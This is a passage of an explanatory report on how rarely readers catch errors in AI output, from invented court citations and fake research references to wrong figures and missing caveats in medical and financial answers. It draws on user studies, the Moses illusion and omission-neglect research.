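| Invented ruling | 10 | Search for the case |
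| False quotation from a ruling | 1 | Search the text of the ruling |
| Misrepresented ruling | 7 | Read the ruling and compare it with the claim |

The database counts cases, and a single case can contain several kinds of error, so the total does not show which kind is most common. Some filings contain no invented rulings. Charlotin's entries for 13 November 2025 include a Vermont case with one false quotation and a New York case in which a lawyer received a public censure over three misrepresented rulings.

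People who look up a source can also stop too early. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and legal claims. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief without checking its citations, and filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the rulings. Someone who checked the corrected brief only for nonexistent rulings or inaccurate quotations would have found nothing wrong.

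The defendants in that case had a strong motive to check. Courts are unusual in this way because each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and a judge may check the citations too. An invented ruling in a memo that nobody opposes could go unnoticed much longer. Even in court, the person who submits the filing is often poorly placed to check it. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in the database involve people representing themselves.

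A database like this contains only errors that somebody eventually caught. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) stressed this point when the database was new, and Charlotin's own description, quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, says that the full number of fake citations is "necessarily wider". The count is therefore a minimum for how many invented citations got past the people who filed them. It can't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many invented citations those people removed before filing, or how many the courts never noticed. The database is probably also skewed toward invented rulings, because checking that a ruling doesn't exist takes a minute, while proving that a real one was misrepresented takes longer and leaves more room for argument.

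Robert reports that cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, and doubts that the problem was ever very large. Part of the fall may disappear as late cases arrive. The legal software vendor Vaquill counted 2,184 cases in the 10 October version of the database, which then grew by 150 in about six weeks. Only 117 cases are from the fourth quarter, which suggests that at least 33 of the additions belong to earlier periods. Even if the fall is real, AI systems may be making fewer errors, or they may be making more of the kind that opponents and judges overlook.

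### Invented references in research papers

Researchers can check references in bulk, so they have less need to wait for complaints. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large online collections, and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

Several patterns suggest that AI is the source of references to non-existent works. These references rose sharply after language models came into wide use. They were especially common in fields that took up AI quickly, in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, and among small teams of early-career authors. They were spread thinly over many papers, so a reviewer is more likely to see one invented entry in a long list of real ones than an obviously fake list.

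The invented sources tended to carry the names of prominent researchers. This probably makes them harder to spot, since a reviewer would expect to see a famous name on a paper in that person's field.

Preprint sites, which post papers before peer review, and journals caught only a fraction of the invented references. Some therefore ended up in published journal articles, even though authors, reviewers and editors had all had a chance to notice them. Some of these people may not have checked the references, since reviewers mostly judge a paper's methods and argument and may never look up its sources. Readers who rely on the published article are still given references that don't exist.

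The audit avoids the main weakness of the court records, because it finds errors that no reader had reported. But it detects only references to works that don't exist. It would miss a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it, just as a search for a ruling's name would miss a misrepresentation of that ruling.

An invented quotation is particularly hard to catch if the speaker is real and could easily have said it. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a nonfiction book about AI, went to print with several invented or misattributed quotations generated by ChatGPT and Claude, according to OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026). Rosenbaum acknowledged the errors and is working with editors to correct future editions.

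### Does an obvious error make people warier?

Wild inventions might teach people to distrust plausible ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with 577 US adults. The task was generating diagrams, not answering questions, so the study applies only indirectly to written answers.

Participants first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, which a person would find easy, while others saw it fail on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning $0.50 for each success. Someone who expects the tool to succeed nine times out of ten, and cares only about average winnings, should be willing to pay up to $0.45. The last column applies this calculation to the failures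 participants had seen.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that would match the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People became only slightly warier as they saw more failures. The average bid fell by 6 cents between the first group and the last, while the success rates participants had seen would justify a fall of 20 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could. Some may also have bid low to avoid a loss.

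The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures are more surprising. The average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only people who rarely or never followed news and other material about AI seemed to react more strongly to easy failures, and only after seeing five of them. This result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

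Participants could compare each diagram with a sketch of what the tool was supposed to draw, and afterwards they saw a summary of how often it had failed, so they did not have to detect any errors themselves. The experiment therefore measures how willing people are to use a tool they know is fallible. It does not show whether someone who has just noticed an absurd error, such as a neon green Sun, will read the next answer more carefully.

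In the 2024 experiment, every participant rated six major fabrications, mixed at random with the other answers, yet minor fabrications still averaged more than 3 out of 5. Seeing absurd answers did not make people reject the plausible ones. It may have made them a little more sceptical, but the size of any such effect is unknown because no group saw only correct answers and minor fabrications.

Some lawyers have repeated the mistake even after someone pointed it out. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found invented quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The filed version had seven more quotations that were either missing from the rulings or misrepresented them, and the judge fined the lawyer $1,000. Masnick (2026) reports on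 another legal team that was caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. These cases show that a specific warning can fail, but we can't tell from them how often it does, because a lawyer who starts checking every citation after one scare is unlikely to appear in such reports again.

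## How often do readers notice a wrong number, date or name?

A wrong number, date or name is hard to notice because everything around it is right. Psychologists studied this problem long before AI assistants existed, often with the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", even though they know that Noah, not Moses, took the animals aboard. Erickson and Mattson described this effect, known as the Moses illusion, in 1981.

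In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people missed the error in trick questions 52% of the time. In their second, people judged statements instead of answering questions, and missed the error about 27% of the time. Asking people to judge a claim seems to help, though the first experiment had only four trick questions. The researchers also checked what people knew, so ignorance of the Bible doesn't explain why they missed the errors.

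### Why a near miss gets through

According to *The Moses illusion*, a discussion of this research, the best supported explanation is that people detect a wrong term in two passes. For the ark question, the process would run like this:

1. The words "animals", "of each kind" and "Ark" bring the biblical story to mind.
2. In a quick first pass, the reader compares "Moses" with that story. Moses has a lot in common with Noah, since both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water.
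3. The match is good enough, so the reader moves on and answers "two".
4. A careful second pass would have exposed the wrong name, but it takes place only if the first pass flags a possible mismatch.

This is partial matching. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses, because Nixon has too little in common with Noah to be a partial match. Research listed by Carnegie Mellon University attributes the failure to the other words in the question, which activate the story so strongly that people overlook the one element that doesn't fit. The correct details in an AI answer could similarly lead readers to overlook a single wrong one.

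Readers can miss an error even when they know the right fact, because they may never reach the stage of reading at which they would use it. Lack of effort doesn't fully explain this, since people still miss such errors when they have an incentive to answer correctly. They also confuse people who have little in common except a surname. Many accept a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon, despite knowing that he was a jazz musician. An AI answer that confuses two researchers or two judges with the same surname could get past readers in the same way.

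In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, people caught more of the misleading questions when a hard-to-read font slowed them down, but they also gave fewer correct answers to a sound question. They may have become more hesitant in general instead of better at telling misleading questions from sound ones. The title of a 1996 paper by Kamas, Reder and Ayers makes a similar distinction, attributing the illusion to "response bias not sensitivity".

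*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, suggests that students should easily spot single-word mistakes and mistranslations, and treats false explanations in convincing language as a greater concern. Students probably would notice a word in the wrong language, but people often miss a single wrong name, such as "Moses" instead of "Noah" in a question about the ark.

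### Numbers often have nothing to clash with

The Moses illusion applies most directly to names and dates that readers already know. Someone who knows that people first landed on the moon in 1969 might miss "1968" in a paragraph about something else, but would be more likely to notice "1869".

Readers don't have the correct value in memory for most numbers in AI answers. Few borrowers, for example, know their lender's early repayment fee. They may have a rough idea of what such fees cost, which would lead them to question a fee of 50% but not a wrong fee of 4%. Readers can therefore miss an error in an unfamiliar number if the figure is plausible, even when it is far from the correct one. Even a careful second reading won't reveal the error unless they look up the figure or work it out.

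Some wrong numbers are easy to correct because readers can work out the right answer themselves. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. In one draft, LearnLM asked a pupil, "So you're saying the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2?" The tutor changed the 2 to a 3. Anyone who remembers how to find a common factor can make that correction in seconds.

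Tutors flagged factual errors in only five of the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, but they could flag only the errors they noticed.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, slightly less than half of students' comments about what makes them suspect an answer mentioned responses that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. An incorrect fee of 4% would not raise suspicion for any of these reasons.

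### A wrong measurement in a buying decision

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested what people do with a wrong figure when nobody has mentioned errors. They asked 90 US workers on Mechanical Turk to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better vehicle had more cargo space relative to its length. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5.

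The first four choices were easy for the AI tool. On the fifth, it tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the 4Runner look like it had less space than the other vehicle when it had more. The error was both a wrong number and a near miss in meaning, because the figure was a real measurement of the right car.

| | Ordinary search | AI search |
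|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, four easy tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, fifth task | 93% | 47% |
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

Nobody in the AI group caught the error. All 27 people who received the wrong information chose the wrong vehicle, and none of them asked the tool again about the same vehicle or measurement. The 47% who chose the right vehicle were the 24 people, out of 51 in the group, who had received correct information.

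With only 27 people, the true detection rate could be as high as about one in ten. The people who chose correctly hadn't spotted an error either. Many had reworded the question or used several searches, and the tool had then given them the right figures. Most of those it misled after a single search had copied the question from the instructions.

After the experiment, the AI group rated the reliability of their results about as highly as the search engine group did. This fits the idea that people didn't notice the error, rather than noticing it and going ahead anyway.

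A second experiment with 120 people used only AI search, this time built on GPT-3. Among people who saw plain answers, 26% chose correctly in the difficult task, well below the 50% expected by chance. Marking uncertain values in colour raised this to more than half. In the group with plain answers, 19 people asked the tool to compare the two vehicles directly in each of the last two tasks. This led to the right choice in the first and the wrong choice in the second, but only two people asked a meaningful follow-up question in either.

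The conditions made checking unlikely. Participants in the second experiment received the same pay no matter how well they chose, and the difficult task always came last, after the tool had done well on the earlier ones. The tool also gave no sources, which some participants complained about. People who spend their own money, or who can see a link beside the figure, may check more often.

### Wrong facts from a statistics tutor

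Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, gave people more reason to check. Their 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, studied introductory statistics with a chatbot programmed to make specific factual errors. They could consult an online textbook and search the web. Every answer had a button for reporting problems, and participants earned a small bonus for reporting errors.

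Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from the university where Li works. Participants who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also reduced learners' belief that they could succeed at the subject.

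The people who reported the fewest errors were not always those whose results suffered most:

| Group | How they differed from other learners |
|---|---|
| People with less experience of chatbots | Less likely to report errors |
| Non-native English speakers | Less likely to report errors |
| People who knew less about statistics | Larger drop in practice scores |
| Women | Larger drop in practice scores |

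Many learners compared an answer with what they already knew and saw no need to check it if they noticed no conflict. This resembles the first pass in the Moses illusion, except that a beginner may not know the correct fact that the error contradicts. Some also assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, and people who trusted it less reported errors correctly more often. A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested shorter answers and expressions of uncertainty as remedies.

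The 15% figure covers false statements about statistical concepts as well as slips. Such statements can be bigger errors than a wrong digit and harder for a beginner to recognise. Some learners may also have noticed a problem without pressing the button. The effect on learning is uncertain too, because the study was quasi-experimental, meaning that learners were not fully randomly assigned to groups. Differences between the groups could explain part of the gap in scores, although the researchers used statistical methods intended to isolate the effect of the errors.

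In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) studied erroneous feedback from an AI maths tutor. Learners rated the feedback as less useful when it contained more errors, but their learning gains did not show the same decline. People who can work through a problem themselves may be able to recover from a bad hint that would mislead someone learning a new concept.

### What the figures of 55% and 44.2% measure

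Medical trainees in a Chinese experiment also accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they know far more about their subject than beginners in statistics do. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o answer 386 questions from a mock exam in general medicine. Experts identified 87 responses with a wrong answer or a flawed explanation. The researchers then showed 137 trainee general practitioners a set of responses, half of them right and half wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The trainees worked in supervised groups so that they couldn't look anything up.

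The abstract gives 55.0% as the trainees' accuracy in detecting errors, but the figure is the share of all their judgments that were right, including judgments of correct answers. Tossing a coin would give 50%. The study's 44.2% figure is ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on the exam's "professional practice" section, after experts had checked its answers, though it is easy to mistake for the trainees' score on complex cases.

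The detection rate is much lower than 55%. It is hard to find in the paper because the researchers defined a "hit" as a correct answer that a trainee accepted, and a "false alarm" as a wrong answer that a trainee accepted.

| What trainees did | Name in the paper | Median rate | Name when the aim is to detect errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | Hit | 86% | Correct acceptance |
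| Rejected a correct answer | Miss | 14% | False alarm |
| Accepted a wrong answer | False alarm | 74% | Miss |
| Rejected a wrong answer | Correct rejection | 26% | Detection |

Trainees caught about a quarter of the errors and wrongly objected to about one in seven correct answers. Their average d′ was 0.39, lower than the 0.75 that Park and colleagues' participants achieved for omissions. The trainees' accuracy was 86% on correct answers and 26% on wrong ones, which averages to 56%, so a score of 55% is compatible with missing most of the errors.

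The 26% is uncertain. Trainees could also answer "uncertain", but the rates add up as if none did, so some of the 74% may have been doubtful rather than convinced. The researchers also excluded five people who had judged everything correctly, which makes the group look slightly worse than it was. The figure covers several kinds of error, including wrong exam answers, calculation mistakes and faulty logic, so it doesn't apply to slips alone.

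The study's results on harder questions are also unclear. Trainees were less accurate on the professional practice section than on the rest. Accuracy was also lower on questions that required higher levels of thinking, but d′ was higher. Even deciding what is wrong with a medical answer can be difficult. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review, describes research in which expert evaluators agreed only moderately on the type of error and the risk to patients.

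### When the right value is fresh in memory

People do much better when they have just seen the right information. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, tested 27 people with 60 pictures that a small AI model had described. For each picture, the researchers chose one accurate sentence and one with an error. Participants looked at a picture for six seconds, then read a sentence about it one word at a time and judged whether it matched the picture.

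Participants caught 91% of errors about how things were related, 89% of errors about which objects were present and 86% of errors about attributes, which include wrong counts. These differences could be due to chance. Accuracy over all 120 sentences was 84%, lower than for any kind of error, which implies that participants wrongly rejected about one in five of the accurate sentences. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2, far higher than the trainees' 0.39.

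| Study | What people were doing | Where they could find the right information | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues, first experiment | Choosing a vehicle | Another search | None (27 people) |
| Li and colleagues | Learning statistics, with a bonus for reporting errors | A textbook or the web | About 15% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Judging exam answers | Their own medical knowledge | 26% |
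| Zhu and colleagues | Comparing a sentence with a picture | A picture seen seconds earlier | 86–91% |

The studies differ too much for a strict ranking, but the two lowest rates come from people who could have looked up the right information and mostly didn't.

These rates also bear on the broadcasters' audit of news answers. Readers of those answers would miss more inaccuracies than omissions if they overlooked more than about 42% of the outdated facts and wrong numbers. In three of the four studies, readers overlooked at least 74% of the errors. News readers may know more about the subject, and they may also miss more omissions in daily life than in an experiment that asks about errors. Still, it is unsafe to assume that slips are easier to catch than missing caveats.

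### Noticed and overruled, or never registered?

A reader who accepts a wrong number may have sensed a problem and dismissed it, or may not have noticed one at all. Zhu and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Averaging the signal over many words shows how the brain typically responds in the first fraction of a second after a word appears.

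If people notice an error and then overrule it, a wrong word that they miss should at first produce the same response as one that they catch. If they never register it, the response should look like the response to a correct word. The researchers compared the three kinds of word in four periods:

| Time after the word appeared | What activity then is thought to reflect | Caught errors vs correct words | Caught vs missed errors | Missed errors vs correct words |
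|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–120 ms | Early attention | Different | Different | No significant difference |
| 120–280 ms | Attention to something unexpected | Different | Different | No significant difference |
| 280–550 ms | Fitting the word's meaning into its context | Different | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 550–750 ms | Re-evaluation | Different | Different | No significant difference |

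The last column supports the view that people never registered the errors they missed. But in the third row, the response to missed errors could not be distinguished from the response to correct words or to caught errors. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may have registered a conflict in meaning without being aware of it, though missed errors should then have produced a different response from correct words. The data for that period fit either explanation.

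Finding no difference here is only weak evidence that none exists, because people missed so few errors. Each person saw 60 faulty sentences and missed around 12% of them, so the averages for missed errors come from about seven sentences per person, compared with more than 50 for caught errors. The researchers calculate that they had about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, so they could easily have overlooked a smaller one.

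They also trained computer programs to use the EEG signal to tell correct words, caught errors and missed errors apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best program scored 0.94 at separating caught errors from correct words when trained and tested on the same person. The best score was 0.53 for separating missed errors from correct words, and 0.55 for separating missed errors from caught ones. If missed errors produced the same signal as correct words, the programs should have separated them from caught errors almost as well as they separated correct words from caught errors. The programs may have had too few missed errors to learn from, so the 0.53 score isn't strong evidence that missed errors don't register.

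The study also can't show that a stronger brain response caused people to catch an error. The errors they caught may have been more blatant, or they may have been paying more attention at that moment. EEG also can't reveal whether someone noticed a discrepancy but accepted the sentence because they thought the picture was ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues found that people do sometimes let a known problem pass.

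The results are hardest to apply to unfamiliar numbers. Wrong counts made up only a small part of the material, and the researchers found no significant differences in brain response between kinds of error. Participants had also all seen the picture, so they could compare the sentence with it. A borrower who has never known the lender's fee has nothing to compare a wrong figure with, and so no mismatch to notice.

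## Why are missing caveats so hard to notice?

If an AI answer about a loan leaves out a repayment fee, nothing in the answer prompts the borrower to check the contract for one. A wrong fee would at least give them a figure to compare with the contract.

A reader can check a statement in an answer by asking whether it is true, but to find an omission, the reader needs a list of what a good answer should cover. That list must come from the reader's own knowledge or from a source outside the answer, such as a loan contract or a second opinion. Checking the answer sentence by sentence may even backfire, because a borrower who has confirmed both interest rates in an answer has a new reason to trust its advice.

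### A short list can look complete

Consumer psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for this insensitivity to missing information. In a 2003 experiment, David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues had 98 business students read a radio advertisement that praised three features of a car, such as its reliability (*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*). The students then divided 100 percentage points among a list of features according to their importance. Half the students had a list of nine features, including the three in the advertisement, and the other half had only those three. Both lists ended with a line for "all other attributes".

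| | List of nine features | List of three features |
|---|---|---|
| Importance given to the three advertised features | 34.7% | 80.8% |
| Importance left for everything else | 65.3% | 19.2% |
| Average rating of the car (−4 to +4) | 0.31 | 1.65 |
| Was the information sufficient? (0 to 9) | 3.12 | 3.90 |

Shortening the list doesn't make the other features less important to a buyer, so students with the short list should also have left about 65% for everything else. They left 19%, even though the last line invited them to think about what was missing. They also liked the car more. (The paper prints the two car ratings in the opposite order, but its text and analysis make clear that the short list produced the higher one.)

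In the same way, a borrower who reads an AI answer comparing two interest rates could base the decision on the rates and give little thought to fees.

Knowing the subject seems to help people notice what is missing. In another of the experiments, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter most in any bicycle. On average they named 2.25 features from the comments they had read and 1.23 from an equally long set that other students had read. For the 18 students who knew most about bicycles, the averages were closer, at 2.22 and 1.78, presumably because they already had a list of important features in mind. That result is tentative because the group was so small.

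Conversational habits may add to the problem. People expect a speaker to mention whatever matters, so they assume that unmentioned fees don't matter. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, since the bicycle experts should have made the same assumption.

Noticing that information is missing doesn't always help. People who notice a gap often fill it with a guess, which then makes them more confident, according to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026). A borrower might notice that the answer doesn't mention fees and conclude that there are none. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014) found that people are more alert to missing information when they think about a choice in concrete terms. Someone about to make the payment may be more likely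 to ask what it will cost than someone wondering in general whether debt is bad.

These experiments show that people judge products too confidently from partial descriptions. No participant had to find a missing caveat in an AI answer, so applying the finding to AI advice is an inference.

### Three inspectors can share a blind spot

Spreadsheets can also contain both kinds of error. An inspector can examine the cell that holds a wrong formula, but a forgotten cost has no cell to examine. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has long argued that spreadsheet errors are extremely difficult to detect. His paper *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* reports an experiment in which 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Students working alone caught 63% of the errors. The groups caught 83%, but only by pooling the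 errors their members had already found.

If every error had been equally hard to find and the students had missed them independently, groups of three would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that group members tended to miss the same errors, although some groups may also have dropped an error that one member had found. These averages combine all eight errors, so they can't show whether the ones everybody missed were omissions. They do show that adding readers has limits, since more readers don't help if none of them thinks of a particular missing cost.

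### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Doctors should have better lists in their heads than students do. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe an experiment by their team at MedStar Health, a US hospital group, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from patients. Four of the drafts contained errors:

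- a misspelt medication name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that failed to convey how urgent a possible blood clot was;
- a reply about a sick child that didn't mention diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to correct each faulty draft adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and only one adequately corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that seven to nine physicians (35–45%) sent each draft without changing a word. So at least four others edited each faulty draft and still left the error in, because improving the wording didn't lead them to the problem.

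The first two errors are inaccuracies. The last two are best classed as harmful omissions, although a reply that plays down a blood clot could also count as a false statement. Medical Economics reports that five physicians flagged the missing ketoacidosis warning, so 15 missed it. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts on average, or about 53 of the 80 chances to catch an error. If 15 of those misses came from the ketoacidosis draft and at least 13 from each of the other three, the total is already 54, so the number of misses for each of those three must have been at or very close to 13.

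| Kind of error | Approximate misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two inaccuracies | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Two harmful omissions | 28 of 40 | 70% |

A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the true miss rate for the ketoacidosis draft were 65%, 15 or more of 20 physicians would still miss the error in about one of every four repeats of the experiment. There were also only two drafts of each kind, so even a large difference might have reflected those particular messages. The experiment shows that physicians miss a great many omissions and inaccuracies, but it provides no evidence that they miss omissions more often.

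The ketoacidosis draft still illustrates how an omission can escape notice. It gave general advice about stomach viruses, and a physician could agree with every sentence of it. A reader would notice the omission only by going back to the child's symptoms and asking what else could cause them.

### How summaries lose their limits

An answer can leave out a caveat and still read as complete. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the limits on whom it applies to, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. The examples below paraphrase some of the pairs they found.

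| What the study concluded | What the AI summary said | What disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| At either of two weekly doses, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. | Dulaglutide is an effective and safe way to improve blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. | The doses, the comparison with a placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index |
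| In patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did. | Enoxaparin prevents symptomatic clots after hip or knee replacement more effectively than aspirin. | The 90 days and the restriction to osteoarthritis |
| Drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more early heartbeats. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. | The past tense |

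The dulaglutide summary is a complete, natural sentence, so a reader who hasn't seen the study has no reason to suspect that a time limit was left out. A suspicious reader could at least check the added word "safe."

Broad conclusions of this kind appeared in 20% of the 100 medical abstracts in the test. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the share rose to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65% for ChatGPT-4o and 89% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. Adding an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies usually raised the share. DeepSeek's went from 46% to 87%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31% to 24%.

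Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for physicians. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the AI summaries. In the abstract, they describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds rise faster than probabilities. For example, if 40% of the expert summaries had broad conclusions, odds five times as high would mean that 77% of the AI summaries did, about twice as many.

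These percentages overstate the number of harmful omissions. The coffee summary counts as a broader conclusion because of its tense, but that change would harm few readers. The researchers didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader claims, or test whether readers notice that the limits are missing. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and companies have since replaced them, so the examples are more useful today than the rates.

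### Omissions in clinical notes

Park and colleagues' experiment gave only weak evidence that AI models make more omissions than other errors. The evidence from research on clinical notes is stronger. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 turn transcripts of 25 primary care consultations into notes, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared each of the 450 notes with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

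| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations per note. The two rates make them look only a little more than twice as common because the omission rate is a percentage of sentences in the transcript, which has far more sentences than the note used for the hallucination rate. An individual hallucination was more likely to be major, so the researchers described hallucinations as more likely to cause harm. But the notes contained 3.4 times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. If doctors missed both kinds equally often, more than three times as many major omissions would stay in the record.

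The imbalance may be smaller than these counts suggest, since one missing fact can take up several sentences of conversation. Some of the set-ups also worked badly. The researchers were refining prompts for their own product, and over one series of four experiments they cut major omissions from 61 to zero. Among other changes, they told the model to record every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever, and always to state whether the patient had drug allergies. A fixed entry for allergies also helps the reader, because it turns an omission into a false statement. If the model writes "no allergies mentioned" when the patient did mention one, the doctor may remember the allergy and notice the error.

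The doctors in this study found omissions by going through the transcript line by line, but a doctor who approves a note at the end of a clinic usually relies on memory.

Biro and Ratwani found a similar pattern in a simulation where two AI note-taking tools listened to scripted consultations. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, and omissions were the most common kind. The gap between omissions and other errors is narrower in some other medical tasks. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that language models working alone on stroke treatment recommendations had an average omission rate of 38.5% and a hallucination rate of 33.6%.

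### When people do notice that something is missing

However, in *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) concluded from two experiments that people recognise incomplete answers more easily than factual errors. The participants, US workers on Mechanical Turk, each read ten questions with one answer apiece and rated the answers on four-point scales.

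The first experiment, with 96 people, used questions that a search system had trouble answering from the pages it found. Such a system may invent an answer, so the researchers wrote correct and incorrect answers, with and without a source. One question was where to combine mountain hiking with visits to wineries famous for Malbec. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina, and the incorrect one was Penedès in Spain, which doesn't produce Malbec.

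The second experiment, with 27 people, used questions with several sides, such as how the Watergate scandal affected President Nixon's legacy. The full answer described the damage to Nixon's reputation and its later recovery. A second version focused on the damage and briefly mentioned an achievement, and a third covered only the damage.

People rated the one-sided answers lower for diversity and balance, with small to medium effects. Factual errors made little difference to ratings of correctness, confidence or satisfaction. The paper's text reports no significant effect of errors, but its results table gives a p-value of 0.014 for their effect on perceived correctness, below the researchers' threshold of 0.05. People may therefore have had a slight ability to spot the errors.

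Several features of the second experiment made the gaps easier to see than a missing repayment fee would be:

- **The rating questions named the problem.** They asked about the range of viewpoints and about balance, which told readers what to look for. The readers who caught only 39.4% of omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment had no such hint.
- **Some questions contained a checklist.** Anyone who asks for the pros and cons of labelling genetically modified food will notice if the cons are missing.
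- **The wording gave the slant away.** The one-sided Watergate answer called the affair one of the most "disgraceful episodes in presidential history". A reader can object to that tone without knowing what has been left out.
- **Readers could compare answers.** Each person saw a mixture of balanced and one-sided answers, though on different topics. Comparison also helped in one of Sanbonmatsu and colleagues' experiments, where the average rating of a thinly described car fell from 1.29 to 0.66 when students read about a second car with different features.

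The choice of topics also made the omissions easier to notice. Before the second experiment, three PhD students judged the answers to each of 12 questions. The researchers then dropped one question because its one-sided answer seemed too balanced, which made the omission hard to see, and another because its full answer did not seem diverse enough. They added this step only for the second experiment, although they describe the errors they planted in both experiments as easy to detect.

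Noticing the factual errors, on the other hand, required knowledge that most participants lacked. People said they were rather unfamiliar with most of the topics in the first experiment, and few can have known which grapes grow in Penedès. The two experiments also used different people, questions and rating scales, and neither produced a detection rate. They show that readers can sense a missing viewpoint when the question, the wording or the researcher points to it. The question "Should I repay my loan now?" gives no such hint, and an answer that leaves out the fee can still sound neutral.

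### When leaving something out is good editing

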